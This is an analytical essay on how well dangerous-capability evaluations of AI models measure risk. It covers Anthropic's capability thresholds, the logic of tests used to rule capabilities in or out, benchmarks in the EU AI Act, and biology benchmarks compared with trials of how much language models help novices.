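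*Section 2*, part of a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on binary thresholds and more on overall risk assessments. Mythos Preview also scored near the top of many of the concrete tests, so Anthropic's conclusion that catastrophic risks remained low involved judgement calls. This approach avoids treating a one-point difference in score as the difference between safe and dangerous, but it gives outsiders less to check because there is no preset cut-off to compare the results with.

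Developers can also avoid setting a cut-off by comparing models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. This comparison is reasonable if the tests rank the two models correctly, but any mistake in the verdict on the stronger model carries over to Opus 4.8. That verdict may also have relied on access restrictions that Opus 4.8 doesn't have.

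For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used several automated tests and trials with people, and concluded that the model could not replace the specialised expertise that CB-2 describes. An outside review by MCNAIR points out that this verdict depends on evaluations that take a lot of human work. The newest automated CB-2 test MCNAIR could find was an RNA design task from May 2026. Trials with people may well be the better evidence, but an outsider can't easily rerun them.

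### "Not ruled out" and "present"

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards against misuse and theft than it had used for earlier models. Anthropic's tests had not established whether the model passed the threshold of being able to help a novice make a weapon, but the company said it could no longer rule this out as clearly as it had for previous models.

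"Not ruled out" means only that the evidence doesn't show that the model lacks the capability. For example, we can't rule out a capability in a model that nobody has tested, whether or not the model has it.

The difference between a possible capability and a confirmed one is easily lost in public. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said around the launch that someone could try to synthesise something like COVID or a more dangerous version of the flu, and that the company's modelling suggested this "might be possible". Despite his hedge, a reader who also heard that Anthropic had introduced stricter safeguards could easily conclude that it had found the capability.

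Anthropic's later verdicts use several different phrasings:

- For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic wrote "we treat the model as having CB-1 capabilities", but not CB-2.
- Anthropic deployed Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same protections, "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities".
- Anthropic considered Claude Sonnet 5's uplift to people who otherwise couldn't develop such weapons to be limited, and stated some uncertainty.
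- For Mythos Preview, *CB Threat Models* gives the verdict as "CB-1 threshold likely crossed".

A company that treats a model as having a capability is making a decision about safeguards. It might do so because it believes the model has the capability, or because it can't rule that out. Saying that a model has "likely crossed" a threshold is a claim about the model itself, so it needs stronger evidence. *CB Threat Models* bases this claim about Mythos Preview and CB-1 on the model's ability to provide specific, actionable information that saves even experts substantial time. But CB-1 is about people with basic backgrounds, and help that works for an expert may not work for them.

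### What a result above or below the cut-off tells us

Some tests work better as rule-out tests, where failing suggests that a model lacks a capability, than as rule-in tests, where passing suggests that it has the capability. For example, a model that fails textbook virology questions probably can't coach a beginner through an experiment, but plenty of models that pass them may not be able to either.

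Suppose, as a simplification, that a model either has a dangerous capability or doesn't, and that 300 out of 1,000 models have it. A test puts 80% of the 300 models that have it at or above its cut-off, along with half of the other 700.

| Result | Models with the capability | Models without it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At or above the cut-off | 240 | 350 | 590 |
| Below the cut-off | 60 | 350 | 410 |

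Of the 410 models below the cut-off, 60 (about 15%) have the capability. Of the 590 above it, 240 (about 41%) do, so most of the models that the test flags lack it. A low score halves the chance that a model has the capability, from 30% to about 15%, while a high score raises it only to about 41%.

Now suppose the developer says it has ruled out the capability only when the chance of it is below 5%. It then can't rule out the capability for either group, even though the capability is more likely to be absent than present in both. "Not ruled out" can mean anything from a 5% chance to certainty.

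A test used to rule out a capability has to catch nearly every model that has it. If this test caught 98% of them instead of 80%, only 6 of the 356 models below the cut-off would have the capability, or about 2%. A test used to rule in a capability has to flag few models that lack it. If the original test flagged only 5% of the models without the capability, instead of half, 87% of the flagged models would have it. Lowering the cut-off usually makes a test better for ruling out and worse for ruling in.

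The meaning of a score also depends on how common the capability is. Suppose models improve until 800 out of 1,000 have it, and the test flags the same share of models with the capability, and the same share without it, as before. Of the 260 models now below the cut-off, 160 (62%) have the capability. A developer that assumed any model below the cut-off was not dangerous would now be wrong about most of them, although the same assumption was right for most of the earlier models.

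If a test is so easy that every new model passes, a pass doesn't change the probability that a model has the capability. Tests that Mythos Preview saturated are close to this point.

Evaluators can't count how many models a test wrongly clears of being able to help a novice make a weapon, because they have no independent way to confirm which models have that ability. Doctors, by contrast, can estimate how often a blood test misses a disease because a biopsy eventually shows who had it.

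### Benchmarks in the EU's AI Act

The EU has written benchmarks into law. Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which regulators evaluate with appropriate tools "including indicators and benchmarks". The article presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The European Commission can also decide that a model's capabilities or impact are equivalent, using criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lists some of these criteria, including the quality or size of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can access.

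The recital defines high-impact capabilities as ones that match or exceed those "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". That is quite close to Boring's definition of intelligence as whatever the tests test, since a recorded capability is one that somebody has measured. The definition is also relative. A model that could help a novice make a weapon could no longer count as having high-impact capabilities once better models appeared, even though it could still give the same help.

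But the recital also requires thresholds and benchmarks to be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and of the systemic risk. The lawmakers therefore seem to have seen benchmarks as indicators of high-impact capabilities rather than their definition, since a benchmark wouldn't need to predict a capability that it defined. They asked for criterion evidence without saying how to get it.

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) suggests one way to turn the definition into a number. As *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* describes it, the method applies principal component analysis to scores from a diverse set of existing benchmarks to find the weighted combination on which models differ most. Regulators could then see which models score as high on that combination as the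 most advanced ones.

This fits the legal definition well, because both concern a model's position relative to the frontier. But the weights come from how benchmark scores vary together, and the calculation includes no measure of harm. A model with modest general capabilities but extensive training in virology might get an unremarkable score and still be dangerous.

### The study of 194,955 questions

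According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, the Act's Code of Practice names loss of control as one of four systemic risks that developers must assess and mitigate. The code also lists 13 capabilities and 9 behavioural tendencies, and Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) asked in *Bench-2-CoP* whether popular benchmarks cover them.

The study used six benchmarks with 194,955 questions in total. More than half came from MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge in 57 subjects. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled each question with the capabilities and tendencies the question tested. As a check, human experts also annotated a sample of 597 questions. The model's agreement with the experts on capabilities was 0.75 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

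No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate or improve itself, or do AI research. Only 31 tested offensive cyber skills, 17 tested knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and 5 tested autonomy. By contrast, an average of 61.6% of each benchmark's relevant questions concerned hallucination, meaning false information that a model presents as fact.

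Some categories appear well covered only because questions that don't properly test them were counted. Prandi and colleagues' method treated tens of thousands of ordinary knowledge questions as tests of the tendency to hallucinate, because a wrong answer to a factual question can count as a hallucination. They also counted 844 questions as relevant to loss of control, but 813 of those concerned misalignment with human values. Most of the 813 were exam questions about ethical theories, and a model's ability to explain utilitarianism isn't evidence of whether it will follow instructions.

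The zeros are probably right for these six benchmarks, although something so rare would probably not appear often enough in 597 questions to show that Gemini could recognise it. The bigger limitation is the choice of benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues' survey lists SecureBio's tests among those that OpenAI and Anthropic use, but the final six benchmarks don't include them. Prandi and colleagues also excluded coding benchmarks because they saw little direct relevance to safety, although coding skill matters for cyberattacks and AI research. They acknowledge that developers commission specialised, often confidential, evaluations from outside organisations such as METR.

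The study shows that a developer can't demonstrate compliance with the code by reporting high scores on popular general benchmarks. This finding is compatible with separate tests for self-replication, which ARC Evals was already running with GPT-4.

*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) overstates this result. It reports that these capabilities receive no coverage "across the entire public benchmark corpus", but Prandi and colleagues had written "the entire benchmark corpus", meaning the six benchmarks they had collected. Adding "public" makes their finding appear to cover all public benchmarks.

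### Do tests help create what they measure?

When people treat a test as if it were the capability it measures, they confuse two separate things. Philosophers and sociologists call this reification, which means treating a measure or category that people created as if it were the thing itself. Some critics of AI testing go further and argue that tests partly create the capabilities they are supposed to measure.

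Grill, in *Constructing Capabilities* (2024), describes capabilities as "contested constructions". When Google launched its Gemini Ultra model in 2023, it reported a score of 90% for a capability called "general", against 86.4% for ChatGPT. The only test behind this score was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, so Google had given the test the name of something much broader. Grill finds the same pattern in how researchers name tasks. "Emotion recognition" systems match people's interpretations of staged photographs rather than detecting what people feel, so Grill would call the task "expression classification". Similarly, accuracy could become "test agreement". Readers would then be less likely to mistake a virology score of 45% for 45% of a virologist's ability, when it means that the model agreed with the answer key 45% of the time.

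Grill also thinks these names persist because they serve the interests of technology companies, which control much of the testing and attract investment by displaying capabilities. Grill's account extends to safety research, where experts forecast when models will reach a given accuracy on a benchmark. If models reach it sooner than forecast, people treat this as evidence that dangerous capabilities are arriving fast.

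A capability can be "constructed" and still be real. A working exploit breaks into a computer whatever anyone calls the test that revealed it. Grill's argument is strongest where the name covers far more than the task, as with "general", and weaker where the task is close to the harm. It also applies less neatly to danger than to ordinary skill, because a developer that reports a dangerous capability may benefit from looking powerful but also takes on costly safeguards and regulators' attention.

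Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, are more concerned with authority. In most industries, experts work out a technical standard, which is an agreed way of doing something, and a recognised body usually approves it. Evaluations then check whether products meet the standard. In AI, they argue, evaluations come first and take the standard's place. Companies and governments describe these evaluations in the language of standards, which gives them the credibility of an agreement that nobody has reached. In June 2025, for example, the US government turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and evaluations are central to its work. Abdu and Jacobs also quote the ARC Prize Foundation, which publishes AI benchmarks and calls them "both technical tools and diplomatic levers".

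CB-2 illustrates the complaint. Anthropic wrote the threshold, chose the tests, decided whether the threshold was met, and revised its wording. The company may have done this conscientiously, and some outsiders reviewed the result, but no standards body had to agree to any of it.

This objection concerns legitimacy more than accuracy, since a company working alone could design a better test than a committee. Abdu and Jacobs don't think making evaluations resemble standards would be enough, because companies have often had too much influence over standards too. They want policymakers to set meaningful standards before the evaluations, and to give domain experts and people affected by the systems a say. For biological weapons, someone other than the developer would then decide how much help to a novice is too much.

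*The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026) comes closest to arguing that tests create capabilities. The argument starts with a "transferability assumption", that doing well on a benchmark means having the broader capability. Once researchers accept this, they design models to do well on the benchmark and judge progress by it. Gradually, they come to understand the capability as the kind of thing the benchmark can detect, so the test confirms a definition it helped to produce.

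Kalaitzidis calls this circularity and distinguishes it from contamination and from Goodhart's law. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops tracking a fixed target once people aim for the measure, whereas in circularity the target also changes.

Suppose evaluators test models for biological danger with troubleshooting questions because these are easy to grade. Developers report the results, and policies start to define the danger as expert-level troubleshooting. A model that is mediocre at troubleshooting but very good at finding suppliers and planning around obstacles would then count as safe by definition. Evaluators couldn't discover the mistake by rerunning the test, however carefully.

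Kalaitzidis proposes stating what the capability requires before designing the test, and rejecting the test if a system without the relevant mechanism could pass it. His worked example is about autonomous learning, and the approach transfers only partly to weapons, because a novice who receives a correct protocol gets the same help whether the model reasoned its way to it or reproduced a pattern from its training data. The mechanism matters when the next problem is new, because a model that only reproduces patterns will probably fail on it. Kalaitzidis thinks researchers should reject his method if ordinary benchmarks predict behaviour in new conditions just as well as the tests it produces.

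There is little direct evidence that this loop has operated in dangerous-capability testing. The rewording of CB-2 could be an early case, because ConductAtlas describes the new definition as more operationally specific. It could also be, as Anthropic says, a clearer statement of what the company had always meant.

### Using a crude indicator on purpose

A capability threshold can work like the legal limit on alcohol in a driver's blood. Lawmakers knew that some people drive badly below the limit and others drive tolerably above it, but they wanted a line that police could check at the roadside. Anthropic put safeguards on Opus 4 without claiming that the model had the capability, so it didn't confuse a test result with the capability itself.

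The EU rules are also fairly explicit that an indicator of capability is not the capability itself. Recital 111 calls training compute "one of the relevant approximations" for a model's capabilities. To allow for error in the indicator, the Commission can adjust the thresholds, add benchmarks, and designate a model that falls below the compute threshold. A provider can ask it to reconsider a designation.

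This reply seems right, but it commits a developer to more safeguards than it may want. In the invented example, 60 of the 410 models below the cut-off had the capability and 350 didn't. Suppose releasing a dangerous model without safeguards is 20 times as bad as putting unnecessary safeguards on a harmless one. Leaving all 410 models unprotected would then be as bad as putting unnecessary safeguards on 60 × 20 = 1,200 harmless models, while protecting them all would put unnecessary safeguards on only 350. The developer should therefore add safeguards to the models below the cut-off too, so the test makes no difference to the decision.

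With those numbers, the test should affect the decision only if a missed danger is between about 1.5 and 6 times as bad as an unnecessary safeguard. Below that range no model should get safeguards, and above it every model should. A developer that thinks the possible harm is catastrophic should presumably add safeguards whatever the score, unless its test is much better than the invented one at catching capable models. Precaution is a good reason to add safeguards when a model's score is high, but leaving them off when the score is low requires evidence that the test rarely misses the capability.

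## Do biology tests measure the ability to help someone build a biological weapon?

Evaluators have come closest to collecting criterion evidence in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 beginners worked in a laboratory for eight weeks, about half of them with help from leading language models. The work was a harmless stand-in for making a dangerous virus, so applying the result to weapons requires further argument. But the trial lets us compare models' scores on biology tests with what people achieve when they use those models.

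### What the questions cover

The simplest of the common tests is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). It has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions, with 1,273 on biology and the rest on chemistry and computer security. Academics and consultants outlined how a biological attack might proceed, from the first idea through design and laboratory work to release. They then wrote questions about what an attacker would need to know, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

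The word "proxy" in the benchmark's name is accurate, because Li and colleagues didn't want to publish dangerous information and instead asked about knowledge that leads up to it, lies close to it or forms part of it. They assume that a model that can answer these questions could usually answer questions about the dangerous information too. They also limited what they asked about the release stage, where most of the questions are about past attacks. The benchmark therefore probably has the least coverage of the parts of weapon-making that differ most from ordinary research.

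Li and colleagues built WMDP to measure hazardous knowledge in models and to test methods for removing it. They write that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one with a high score may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps. WMDP is therefore more useful for ruling out a dangerous capability than for confirming one.

The research organisation FutureHouse designed LAB-Bench to test whether a model would make a useful research assistant in biology, not to measure danger. Its multiple-choice questions cover tasks such as interpreting figures, working with DNA sequences and, in ProtocolQA, finding the faulty step in a protocol. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) doubt that the errors planted in ProtocolQA resemble those people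 make in laboratories. They also point out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol.

SecureBio wanted the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to cover knowledge that nobody can look up. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed over 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions without knowing who wrote them, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer with a web search. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. SecureBio excluded general laboratory methods and a small amount of material it considered too hazardous.

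The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers similar practical problems for pathogens that could be used in weapons. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* lists it among the organisation's non-public benchmarks, along with the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which covers routine laboratory work, and World Class Biology, which has free-form questions about research scenarios. Keeping the questions private makes it less likely that models have trained on them, but it also prevents outside critics from examining them.

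Judged by content alone, VCT and HPCT are clearly better than WMDP at testing the ability to help someone build a biological weapon, because they cover problems that stop experiments, which experts chose from experience. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk about SecureBio's work, Cai points out an important limitation of VCT, that it tests only single question-and-answer exchanges.

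### What it means to outscore a virologist

In 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on VCT, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions that SecureBio had matched to their specialities, and o3 outscored 94% of them on those questions. According to SecureBio, the first model to beat the median expert was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024.

These numbers may exaggerate the gap between models and virologists. In the multiple-response format, each question has between four and ten statements, and a test-taker gets credit only for selecting all the correct ones and none of the others. Suppose every question had six statements, and the chance of judging one correctly didn't depend on the others. Somebody who judged 78% of statements correctly would score about 22% on the test, and somebody who judged 87% correctly would score about 43%. So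 a score about twice as high could come from getting nine more statements right in every hundred.

The virologists whom o3 outscored also worked under conditions that don't suit virology. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. But the SecureBio virologist who described the test recalls that troubleshooting mostly meant asking colleagues.

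The VCT answer key reflects what a few virologists agreed on. SecureBio thinks that individual experts are worse than expected at identifying the consensus of their field, while models are surprisingly good at it because they have learned from so many experts' writing. If so, a high VCT score means that a model gives the advice a small group of virologists would agree on. That advice seems useful to a beginner, provided the group is right. SecureBio found a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the key, and it asks how to measure progress once expert knowledge is no longer a reliable standard.

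### Scores in 2026

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives more recent scores. It compares Beam with twelve other open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

| Test | Questions used | Human reference | Beam | Best of the 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, second version, text only | 107 | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| HPCT | 100 | 31% | 61% | 61% (Beam) |
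| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| World Class Biology | 96 | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |

The VCT scores aren't directly comparable with o3's 43.8%, because SecureBio has since revised the test and Reflection AI left out the 172 questions that need an image. The human baselines are also not quite equivalent. Experts scored 21.1% on the text-only VCT questions, while SecureBio describes the HPCT figure, 31%, as above the median expert's score.

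All 13 models comfortably beat the HPCT reference, with scores from 48.3% to 61%, so beating experts on this test no longer distinguishes modern models from one another. Beam came first, but the top five models were within one percentage point of each other, and a score of 61% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

Reflection AI rated the biological risk of Beam, the model with the highest HPCT score, as "Limited". This rating is compatible with the score because the company was asking whether Beam adds to the risk from comparable models that people can already download. But the company therefore did not treat a score nearly twice the expert reference as a warning by itself.

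The company says VCT doesn't directly assess whether a model is willing to give harmful help, whether laboratory work succeeds, or how much a model improves a user's experiments. The last two are most of what people mean by helping someone build a biological weapon.

### Novices at a computer

A model that answers test questions well by itself could still be of little use to a beginner. Zhang and colleagues gave questions from eight biology and general-science tests to people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten people with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology answered the multiple-choice and written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with language models and tasks with only the ordinary internet. Another 47 people, with technical backgrounds and some Python experience, worked on longer coding tasks. Each usually did one task, either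 with or without language models. The available models, mostly from the first half of 2025, included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later, Claude Opus 4.

On VCT, novices scored 5.1% with only the internet and 27.7% with models. On HPCT, models raised the score from 10.4% to 41.3%. Novices with models did better than the internet-only group on seven of the eight tests. The exception was a long virology task, on which they scored 53.4% and the internet-only group scored 58.2%. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper for that task, so participants didn't need to find it, a step a model might have helped with.

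In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices' adjusted accuracy was about 5% without models and a little over 17% with them, or about three and a half times as high. The paper describes novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

The novices with models also outscored the experts on VCT (27.7% against 22.2%) and on HPCT (41.3% against 31%). This comparison favours the novices, because they had up to 90 minutes for each question and the experts had at most 30. Both groups of novices had the extra time, so it can't explain the difference between them.

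Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, models alone scored 49.2% and novices with models scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, so novices were apparently overruling correct answers or failing to get them from the models.

The study is good evidence that beginners can use a model's knowledge to answer test questions better, although only ten people answered most of the tests and some participants had experience evaluating language models. It is weak evidence about what beginners could do in a laboratory. It measured scores on the same sort of questions that evaluators already give to models, so it can't show whether those questions predict anything else.

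### Novices at the bench

Hong and colleagues ran their trial in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions.

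The participants worked on five tasks that together model how a scientist makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and gave them an inventory that included materials they didn't need. The main outcome was completion of the three central tasks: keeping cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a kind of virus that scientists use in gene therapy. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each came from.

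The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Hong and colleagues chose them for their performance on tests including VCT and ProtocolQA. The trial is therefore one of the most direct checks so far of whether models that do well on those tests help beginners in practice.

Only 4 of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, against 5 of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%).

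The models seem to have helped with some of the steps. In the cell-culture task, 53 people with models succeeded (68.8%), compared with 42 without (55.3%), a difference that just misses the usual standard of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, 51 of 64 with models succeeded, compared with 40 of 64 without, which is statistically significant. But that comparison is less trustworthy because it leaves out people who dropped out after being assigned to groups. The group with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

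Because so few people finished, the researchers pooled results from all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that a model would make a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. For the three central tasks together, they estimated a factor of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

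### What nine completions can rule out

Nine people finished the central tasks, four with models and five without, so two more finishers in the group with models would have reversed the direction of the result. Hong and colleagues' 95% interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with models making beginners anywhere from about a quarter as likely to finish to more than two and a half times as likely.

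The table compares the observed result with what we would expect under several assumptions. Every row except the last assumes that beginners without models normally succeed at the internet group's rate of 5 in 76.

| Assumption about the models | Expected completions among 77 people |
|---|---|
| They make no difference | 5 |
| They double the success rate | 10 |
| They multiply the odds of success by 4.16, as on the computer-based tests | 17 |
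| They raise the success rate to 40.4%, as the researchers assumed when planning the trial | 31 |
| *Observed* | *4* |

The trial is fairly strong evidence against the last two assumptions and weaker evidence against a doubling. If the normal rate were exactly 5 in 76, a group whose chances had doubled would produce four or fewer completions only about 2% of the time. But that rate comes from only five completions, and the interval that accounts for this uncertainty still includes a doubling.

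A rough 95% interval for the difference in success rates runs from 10 percentage points lower with models to 7 points higher. The trial therefore makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models would help 20 more beginners in every 100 complete this work, but the results are consistent with either no extra successes or five. Five more would nearly double the success rate, which would matter a great deal if many people were trying to make a weapon, and much less if almost nobody was.

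Hong and colleagues had expected a much easier task, planning for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. A panel of experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. At the internet group's actual success rate, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The most likely outcome was therefore no significant difference, even if the models were moderately useful.

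### Why the high scores didn't carry over

The trial had too little statistical power to detect a modest benefit, but it would probably have detected one as large as that on the computer-based tests, which would have meant about 17 completions instead of 4. Low power therefore doesn't explain why the benefit was so much smaller in the trial.

The age of the models doesn't explain this difference either, because Zhang and colleagues' novices used much the same generation of models as Hong and colleagues' participants, and some of the same ones. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case, and newer models might well help more in a laboratory. But inferring this from newer models' higher test scores assumes the connection between scores and laboratory work that the trial failed to find. Reflection AI says it is in the early stages of its own wet-lab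 trials for more capable models.

Many people would expect hands-on skill to be the obstacle. No multiple-choice question tests whether someone can keep a flask sterile or recognise healthy cells under a microscope. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. This suggests that they learned more from watching someone do the work than from reading instructions.

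The results for individual tasks don't fit this explanation very well, though. Cell culture depends heavily on sterile technique and a trained eye, yet it showed the clearest benefit from models. It was also easier for both groups than the researchers had expected. The models did badly at DNA assembly, where much of the difficulty is intellectual. They often gave participants incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but their requests were correct about as often.

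This is a problem for the tests, because Hong and colleagues had chosen the models partly for their scores on questions about planning this kind of DNA assembly. One possible explanation is that experts write the test questions, so the questions already contain the relevant facts in the correct terms. A novice may not know which facts are relevant or notice when an answer is wrong. If so, the tests would be a reasonable measure of how much a model helps a trained biologist but a poor one for novices.

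Other evidence suggests that beginners did not use the models as effectively as they could have. Two in five participants with models never uploaded a photograph, although more than two-thirds of the original VCT questions include an image. The participants' only training in using the models was a four-hour introduction before the trial. Over the eight weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

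People who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, which suggests that the problem was not simply too little use. But this comparison is hard to interpret, because people who are stuck probably ask more questions.

I think the way novices and models work together matters most, because it explains results in both studies. Novices with models did worse than models alone on computer tasks, and they struggled to get accurate advice in the laboratory. Hands-on skill probably matters too, but the trial gives surprisingly little evidence that it was the main obstacle.

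Automation could reduce both obstacles. In *ABC-Bench*, another SecureBio test, models act as agents and write scripts or protocols for biological tasks. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* describes an attempt to repeat one of these tasks with a real laboratory robot. A person gave the model the kit's instructions, the locations of the materials and live photographs of the robot's deck. Cai also reports that SecureBio has validated some model-written protocols in a laboratory. This is a different kind of criterion evidence because it concerns what a model can do with good equipment and a cooperative assistant, which most beginners don't have.

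Hong and colleagues' trial could also be misleading about weapons for reasons unrelated to scores. It was easier than a real attempt because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and let participants do the tasks separately. But the participants were paid volunteers who could work for only four hours a day over eight weeks, and a determined attacker could take much longer.

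### Company trials and their cut-offs

Most trials with human participants have graded written plans instead of laboratory work. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviews four early ones. In the first, from 2023, small groups of students without scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack. The researchers concluded that language models would make pandemic agents widely accessible, but they had no comparison group with only the internet. The research organisation RAND then ran a study of 45 participants with such a group and found no significant difference between the plans. OpenAI found no significant uplift from GPT-4 among 100 participants, half of whom had biology PhDs. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 without giving the number of participants.

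Anthropic later set a numerical cut-off for a trial with Claude Opus 4, in which participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon. According to Ho and Berg, the internet-only baseline was 25%, and uplift of five times that baseline would indicate "significant additional risk". That would require a score of 125%, so no model could reach the cut-off if scores can't go above 100%. Ho and Berg note that the scale may have no such maximum, but Anthropic published neither the range nor the grading scheme.

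Any cut-off expressed as a multiple has a version of this problem. A model that raises scores from 2% to 10% provides a fivefold uplift, while one that raises them from 25% to 95% provides less than a fourfold uplift. The second model is probably more worrying. The multiple also depends on how good the control group is at searching the internet, which has nothing to do with the model.

Reflection AI compared two models, Beam and Kimi K3, by asking 20 people without a scientific education to each spend five hours writing a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. An expert graded the plans against 14 indicators. Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, and so did eight of the ten with Kimi K3. The average was 0.4 points with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but one person with Kimi K3 scored 56. Without that person, the Kimi K3 average would have been about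 1.

Kimi K3 had scored 60% on HPCT, nearly twice the expert reference. Like the much larger laboratory trial, this small trial suggests that a model can do very well on the questions while most of the novices who use it make no progress.

Reflection AI's conclusion that neither model gives novices material uplift goes further than the trial supports. The trial had no group without a model, so it measured the difference between Beam and Kimi K3, not the uplift from either. The outlier who scored 56 also deserves attention, because if one novice in ten can get much further than the rest, the average will hide the people who matter most for the risk.

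### How much do the tests bear on risk?

In June 2025, Ho and Berg examined the biology tests of eight AI companies. Multiple-choice and similar automatically graded questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models had reached top scores on nearly all the public tests of this kind, with VCT the main exception. The companies had described most of their other tests too briefly for outsiders to tell what they measured. Ho and Berg accept that some details would help attackers, but they do not accept that this explains everything the companies left out, such as the range of possible scores.

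They also think the tests' virology questions don't address the arguments of the people most sceptical about AI and biological weapons. One argument is that the real obstacle is physical skill, which people acquire only by practising. Another is that an attacker needs an expensive laboratory that is hard to assemble secretly.

Even so, Ho and Berg conclude that the tests leave the danger plausible, and that Anthropic's precautions for Claude Opus 4 were largely justified. Their conclusion is about what the evidence doesn't rule out, and the later laboratory trial doesn't overturn it. The trial's results are compatible with a doubling of success rates, so they don't rule out meaningful help for some novices.

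Peppin and colleagues are more sceptical, and concluded that language models at the time posed no immediate risk. They describe an attack as a chain in which someone must form the intention, find the information, produce the biological material, test it and release it. They knew of no empirical study that linked better access to information with success at the later stages. They recommend that researchers study the whole chain and pay more attention to AI tools made specifically for biology.

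Their criticism of the tests holds up well. Hong and colleagues have since studied part of the missing connection and found it much weaker than the scores would suggest. The critics' conclusion about risk is harder to defend from the same evidence. They relied on small studies that found no significant uplift, and small studies often miss real effects. They also cited Anthropic's finding of "minor uplift" as consistent with the other studies, although they noted that its statistical significance was unclear.

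If an attack is a chain of stages, help with one stage can raise the chance of success even when the other stages stop most attackers. Suppose 10% of would-be attackers could solve the laboratory problems that VCT covers, and 1% of those could do everything else. One attacker in 1,000 would succeed. If a model raised the first figure to 20%, two in 1,000 would succeed, which is still few but twice as many. This calculation assumes that the people the model helps are as good at the remaining stages as the people who needed no help, which is doubtful for novices.

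VCT covers the problems on which virologists think people are most likely to fail without experienced guidance. SecureBio partly accepts the objection that a person has to know a lot of virology before they can ask questions like these, but replies that textbooks, tutorials and chatbots can get a beginner to the point where the next problem needs an expert. If a model can supply the expert's guidance, it removes an obstacle that used to hold people back, whether or not they also need manual skill.

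Ho and Berg add that some hard-to-find knowledge isn't physical skill. For example, it may take years at the bench to learn why a culture keeps dying, but a colleague who knows can explain it in a sentence. They also report that virologists don't seem to consider physical skill much more important than the other obstacles. VCT is therefore relevant to risk even though it omits physical skill, and Ho and Berg consider it substantially more informative than WMDP or LAB-Bench.

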